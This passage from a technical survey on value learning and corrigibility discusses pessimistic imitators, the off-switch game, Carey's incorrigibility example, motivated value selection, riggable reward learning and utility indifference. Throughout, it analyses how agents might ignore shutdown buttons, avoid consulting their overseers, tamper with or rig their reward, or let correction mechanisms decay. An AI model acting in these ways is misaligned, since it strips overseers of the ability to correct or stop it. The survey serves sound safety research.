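The remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading theory of the mentor's behaviour assigns to it, and asks for help with whatever probability is left over. If one theory assigns three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another assigns them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and asks for help with probability 0.2. As long as the true theory is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely than the mentor to take a given action. An agent that stays close to this imitator therefore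 stays at least as close to the mentor.

The probability of a request for help tends to zero, since the sum of the cubes of these probabilities over all time is finite. But Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They thought an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but where catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant theory.

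### What these agents learn about utility

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent learn to predict reward, which identifies the correct utility function only if the reward tracks that function. Suppose the household robot receives a reward whenever its owner presses a button to show that she is pleased. The reward could depend on her being pleased or on the button being pressed. If she alone presses the button, and only when she is pleased, both theories predict the same rewards, so the robot can't learn from experience which is correct.

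If only the owner has ever pressed the button, and a short program can detect the robot pressing it, a Golden Handcuffs robot with a large enough L won't press it. The robot avoids the situation where the two theories would disagree, without learning which is correct.

Handing control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations doesn't help with familiar actions. Suppose a robot's mentor has sometimes pushed papers into a drawer, and the owner saw a clear desk and pressed the reward button. The robot may then push every pile into a drawer, earning high rewards while the owner searches for her papers.

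Kosoy's agent does not learn its utility function, because the designer supplies the reward function. If that function is wrong, the agent pursues the wrong goal, though it very probably takes only actions that the mentor might take.

Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't use a reward function, so their bound holds for every function that gives each step a reward between 0 and 1. If the designer rescales "clear" and "keep" to that range, the robot does nearly as well as its mentor on both. This is an advance guarantee, up to the regret, with the mentor rather than shutdown as the baseline, and the designer doesn't have to list the candidates. But the robot achieves it by predicting the mentor's choices, so it doesn't find out which candidate is correct, as with the cleaner who always boxes the papers.

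## Human intervention as evidence, and the incentive to influence it

An agent with a mentor decides for itself when to hand over control. People may also want to step in unasked, for example by pressing a shutdown button, and the agent could treat this as evidence that it has the wrong utility function. Taylor considers such a button in her third rule, which also gives the minimax agent a main goal, u:

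$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\Big(\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid O;\pi,u] \;+\; \min_{v\in V}\,\mathbb{E}[v(X)\mid O;\pi,v]\Big)$$

As in Armstrong's satisficer, the main goal has only a small weight, ε.

### How much a candidate can lose

Suppose the designer shifts u, like the candidates, so that shutdown scores zero. Shutdown's total is then zero, so the chosen policy π̂ has a total of at least zero. Rearranging gives

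$$\min_{v\in V}\,\mathbb{E}[v(X)\mid O;\hat\pi,v] \;\ge\; -\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid O;\hat\pi,u] \;\ge\; -\varepsilon\,u_{\max}$$

where u_max is the highest expected value of u that any policy can achieve. If ε is 0.01 and u_max is 100, no candidate loses more than 1 unit. If some policy would add 3 units to every candidate without lowering u, the chosen policy must have a total of at least 3. At most 1 of this can come from u, so every candidate gains at least 2.

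Suppose "clear" is the main goal in the earlier table where the robot could file the originals and shred the copies. The robot then boxes the papers if ε is below 0.2, files them if ε is between 0.2 and 5.5, and throws them out only if ε is above 5.5.

Unlike the original guarantee, this bound depends on the units of utility. A loss of 1 unit is minor if the owner loses 20 units when her papers are thrown out. If the designer had scaled "keep" so that she lost only 0.5 units, the bound would allow the robot to throw them out. The designer also needs to know u_max. If the agent finds a way to raise u to 10,000, a candidate could lose 100 units.

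### A shutdown signal as evidence

Suppose a project is worth 100 units if u is correct, but would cost 0.9 units if the only other candidate, v, is correct. Before the project starts, the owner presses a shutdown button with probability 0.02 if u is correct and 0.5 if v is correct. With ε at 0.01, the scores are:

| Policy | Weighted score on u | Score on v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on regardless | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
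| Stop if she presses the button | 0.98 | −0.45 | 0.53 |
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent plans to stop when the human presses the button, because carrying on would subtract 0.45 from the total through v and add only 0.02 through u. The gain through u is small because the human rarely presses the button when u is correct.

Taylor notes that this works only if O doesn't screen off the signal. Suppose O records the owner's opinion of the project and, given that opinion, she is 30 per cent likely to press the button whichever candidate is correct. Obeying the button then scores 0.7 − 0.63 = 0.07, so the agent carries on even if she presses it.

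The agent must also follow the plan it made in advance. If it added the button press to O and recalculated, continuing would score 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and stopping would score 0, so it would ignore the button.

Even an agent that responds to the button might not stop at once. Suppose the owner presses it when the project is under way and has already lowered v by 0.3 units. If the agent can repair the damage, doing so raises its lowest score, so it starts the repair. Taylor thinks this could be quite dangerous. The bound limits the expected loss, but people may not trust the agent to calculate that loss correctly, and would rather it just shut down.

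### The off-switch game

A Bayesian agent can have a reason to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game in which a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot aims to maximise her utility but is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

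If she allows the action exactly when U is zero or more, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

Without a box, the household robot still expects a utility of 4 from throwing the papers out immediately. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.75 × 12 = 9, because the owner stops the robot whenever she needs the papers. The advantage of waiting, Δ, is 5. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, no matter how confident it is that the action is good.

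People make mistakes, though. Let π_H(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. If the robot's belief about U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

where π_H′ measures how sharply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if lightning operated the switch at random. The first is what it gains because her choices depend on U. A car taking a toddler to preschool has a good idea of what to do, and the toddler's choices say little about U, so the car shouldn't offer him an off switch.

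A designer can't simply make the robot more uncertain to strengthen the incentive. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was accurate, and exaggerated uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from. In the game, the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

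*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little error can remove the incentive. A robot is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, compared with 40.5 for waiting for a perfectly reliable answer. If her answers are misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the robot books without asking. The household robot has more at stake, and would wait unless its owner's answers were wrong more than 36 per cent of the time.

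Neth distinguishes deferring from learning. If Alice's answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time, the robot is willing to hear one, but it will book regardless of what she says. Deferring would mean giving up the choice of whether to book.

Neth also warns that agents concerned with the worst case may avoid information. This can make a minimax robot inactive. Without a box, and with an owner who errs 1 per cent of the time, waiting scores 11.88 on "clear" and −0.2 on "keep", so the robot switches itself off, which scores 0 on both. But if every candidate favours an action, a minimax robot acts without waiting for its owner. For example, an action that scores 5 on one candidate and 3 on the other has a lowest score of 3 if the robot acts at once and 2.97 if it waits.

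In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot may know things that the person doesn't, so the best joint strategy sometimes has it avoid shutdown even when she is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange limited messages can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind obeys shutdown requests under four conditions, including that it knows what the person observes and that she never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

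### When the robot's model is wrong

The household robot waits because it accounts for the possibility that throwing the papers out is bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that fails to do so because of a programming error.

The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it value the risky option at 2 + 52θ. It is still uncertain about θ, but it expects at least 2 from the risky option either way, so nothing the human recommends can change its choice. When the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which happens 5 per cent of the time, people lose 50 units, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.9 to the average, because the robot can never earn more than 2, so people would be better off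 without it.

Adding a shutdown button that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 units from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. A minimax agent would also ignore the button if the correct utility function were missing from V and every candidate in V assigned more utility to carrying on than to shutting down.

If the designer hard-codes obedience to the button, the human can order the safe option and press the button if the robot disobeys. This yields 1 unit when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the button if it can reach its goal another way. Offering it a large reward for shutting down also fails, because a working robot will then shut down too and do nothing useful.

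Testing the model first may not reveal the error. Under one proposal, the robot obeys every order for a trial period, then acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey imagines a robot that mistakes two actions for one. The human always orders the better one, so the robot's predictions appear perfect. Once it acts alone, it always performs the worse one, even if the better one is shutting down.

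Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it assumes that the robot has accurate beliefs about the human's utility. Carey points out that people need a shutdown button most when an error of this kind has occurred. He would prefer the button to depend on a small module that programmers can verify, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it.

### Motivated value selection

An agent whose goals depend on what people tell it may try to influence what they say. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) calls this motivated value selection and illustrates it with "Cake or Death", an example named after an Eddie Izzard sketch.

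An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which utility function is right. Suppose it knows they would say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will keep giving each utility function a weight of one half, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to ask.

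A cruder design avoids asking even when it can't predict the answer, because it judges its later actions by its present values. Asking leads to one cake or three deaths with equal probability. These are worth 0.5 and 1.5 by its present values, so asking is worth 1 on average, while not asking is still worth 1.5.

An ordinary Bayesian can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction, because it would already have moved them. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about values. If C_u means that u is the correct utility function, then for every u, every action a and every fact h,

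$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C_u \mid h, a)\big] = P(C_u \mid h)$$

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The condition has to hold given each fact h, because otherwise an agent can avoid statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever is easier, cake or death, or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects to make three of the easier option, for an expected score of 1.5. If its programmers would tell it that the harder option is right, asking them would lower the expected score to 1. Cake and death are equally likely to be the harder option, so asking leaves its overall probability for "cake" at one half, but it still has a reason not to ask. If cake is easier, however, asking would lower the probability of "cake" from one half to zero, which violates the condition.

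An agent that satisfies the condition still has an incentive to seek information that would improve its decisions. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent, and he thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways an agent can control what it learns. The paper describes a learning process ρ by the probability P(R | h, ρ) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent's prior over possible environments μ is ξ.

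A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the correct reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

A process is unriggable if the agent can't change what it will learn on average. Let e_ρ(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected value of e_ρ(h) is the same under every policy.

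Their example is a child choosing between careers in banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, whose answer settles the matter. The banking reward function pays 10 and the medical one pays 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. The same process can be safe or unsafe depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Type of process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
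| Each parent is independently equally likely to name either career | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whomever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess match, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. The probability of each reward function stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions.

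Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that earns less than another under every possible reward function. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is more than a doctor's reward of 1, even though asking the father would have been 1 unit better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Their main theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others but preserves their weighted averages. An agent with an unriggable process therefore never sacrifices reward with certainty.

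They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process gives the same average reward function after each history as some uninfluenceable one. But the matching uninfluenceable process can treat a reward function that neither parent recommended as correct. For example, one construction that matches the child's process when the parents answer independently makes the correct reward function "one and a half times banker minus half of doctor" in the world where both parents say "banker".

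Taylor's second and third rules are uninfluenceable as long as the agent can't change which candidate is correct. They score "clear" only in worlds where "clear" is correct, and persuading the owner to say "clear" doesn't make it correct in other worlds. But if the designer defines the correct candidate as whatever the owner says next week, the agent can change it by changing the owner's answer.

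### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by fixing a default policy, π₀, and defining the correct reward function by what the process would have learned under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

Armstrong and colleagues explain uninfluenceable learning with the example of an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is written in the envelope within the next hour, the agent can write its own. If they tell it to maximise the reward function that someone would have written there had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) also look for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.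 Armstrong and colleagues classify that paper's counterfactual reward modelling as uninfluenceable.

In an experiment, an agent in a small grid could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step cost 0.1. The father was nearer than the mother, and an agent that asked neither parent gave each career a weight of one half. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treated whatever she would say as correct. By that standard, the two agents ended up with these rewards:

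| The agent's belief | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer is independently 50/50 | Asks the father: 2.45 on average | Asks the mother: 5.0 on average |
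| The parents agree, 50/50 | Asks the father: 5.2 on average | Asks the father: 5.2 on average |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking, because it expected a reward of 4.9 as long as its reward function remained undecided. When the mother would say "banker", it walked over to ask her even though it already knew her answer, because its reward function changed only once it had heard her.

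The counterfactual agent did better partly because the researchers judged performance by that agent's definition of the correct reward. If the father had been right whenever the parents disagreed, the agent that asked him would have done better. The designer has to choose a default policy under which people would give good answers, because the agent will treat those answers as correct even if they are mistaken.

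The agent can learn from what actually happens only if that is evidence of what would have happened under the default policy. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent made the longer trip to ask the mother, because the father's answer gave no information about hers. When the parents always agreed, the agent could learn as much from his answer as from hers.

This can prevent people from changing an agent's goal after they have seen its work. Suppose the household robot's goal is whatever its owner would have said on Friday if the robot had stayed off. On Monday the robot clears the study, and on Tuesday the owner discovers that she needs the papers. If the robot is sure that she would still have said "clear" on Friday, her complaint doesn't change its goal. If it is unsure, it treats the complaint only as evidence of what she would have said.

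A shutdown signal loses value as evidence in the same way. People press the button because of what an agent is doing, and nobody would have pressed it if the agent had stayed off. The signal is evidence only if it reveals something about what people would have said if the agent had been off. Both this method and Taylor's baseline therefore depend on forecasting what people would do without the agent.

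Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

People can keep the ability to change an agent's goal if the agent has no preference about whether they do. Armstrong's indifference method compensates the agent for each change. The forum post *Proper value learning through indifference* compares this to persuading a donor to switch charities. Suppose she gives £10 a day to one charity and thinks a pound given to another does a tenth as much good. She loses nothing by switching if someone else gives the first charity £9 a day.

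When an instruction changes the agent's utility function from u to v, the agent replaces u with

$$v \;-\; \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u]$$

Here u → v means the change takes effect, and u → u means a random event with a tiny probability permanently blocks it. Suppose the agent would expect 50 units of u if it kept its goal and 8 units of v if the goal changed. After the change, its expected utility is 8 − 8 + 50 = 50, the same as before, so it gains nothing by preventing the instruction, encouraging it, or influencing which new goal people choose.

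Until the change, the agent behaves as if the instruction will never get through. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a similar approach called ignorance, which builds agents that act as though shutdown were certain not to happen. Armstrong's agent acts this way without holding a false belief, but it can behave strangely. If it can gain 10 units of u today or 12 next week, it waits for the 12 even when it knows its goal will change tomorrow. It would also sacrifice anything it will value tomorrow for a tiny gain today. For example, a robot that expects to switch from "clear" to "keep" overnight would throw the papers out this evening.

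The agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that changes its goals, so it might let the mechanism decay or build other agents that lack it. Armstrong reports both objections from a paper he wrote with Nate Soares and others. Carey finds a related flaw in a simple version that calculates the compensation only when the agent reaches the button. The agent would avoid the button for even a slight gain, such as from reusing the button's parts. Making the agent exactly indifferent at every moment would leave its choice undefined, and if it let people break every tie, it would have to defer to them about everything.

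A commenter under the forum post objected that such an agent doesn't learn values, but holds still "while values are force-fed to it", and that a saboteur could supply those values. The reply was that the agent receives compensation only for changes made through a process that the designer has specified, such as a conversation with certain people, and resists all others. But the agent has no incentive to find out what those people want. The counterfactual agent walked to the mother because her answer was evidence about its goal, whereas an indifferent agent wouldn't go anywhere to hear an instruction.

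Indifference also doesn't limit what the agent does before the instruction arrives. An indifferent agent accepts the new goal immediately, but it may already have thrown away something worth 20 units, or 20,000, under that goal. Taylor's third rule, with ε at 0.01 and u_max at 100, keeps every candidate's expected loss to 1 unit, though the agent may not stop when people tell it to.
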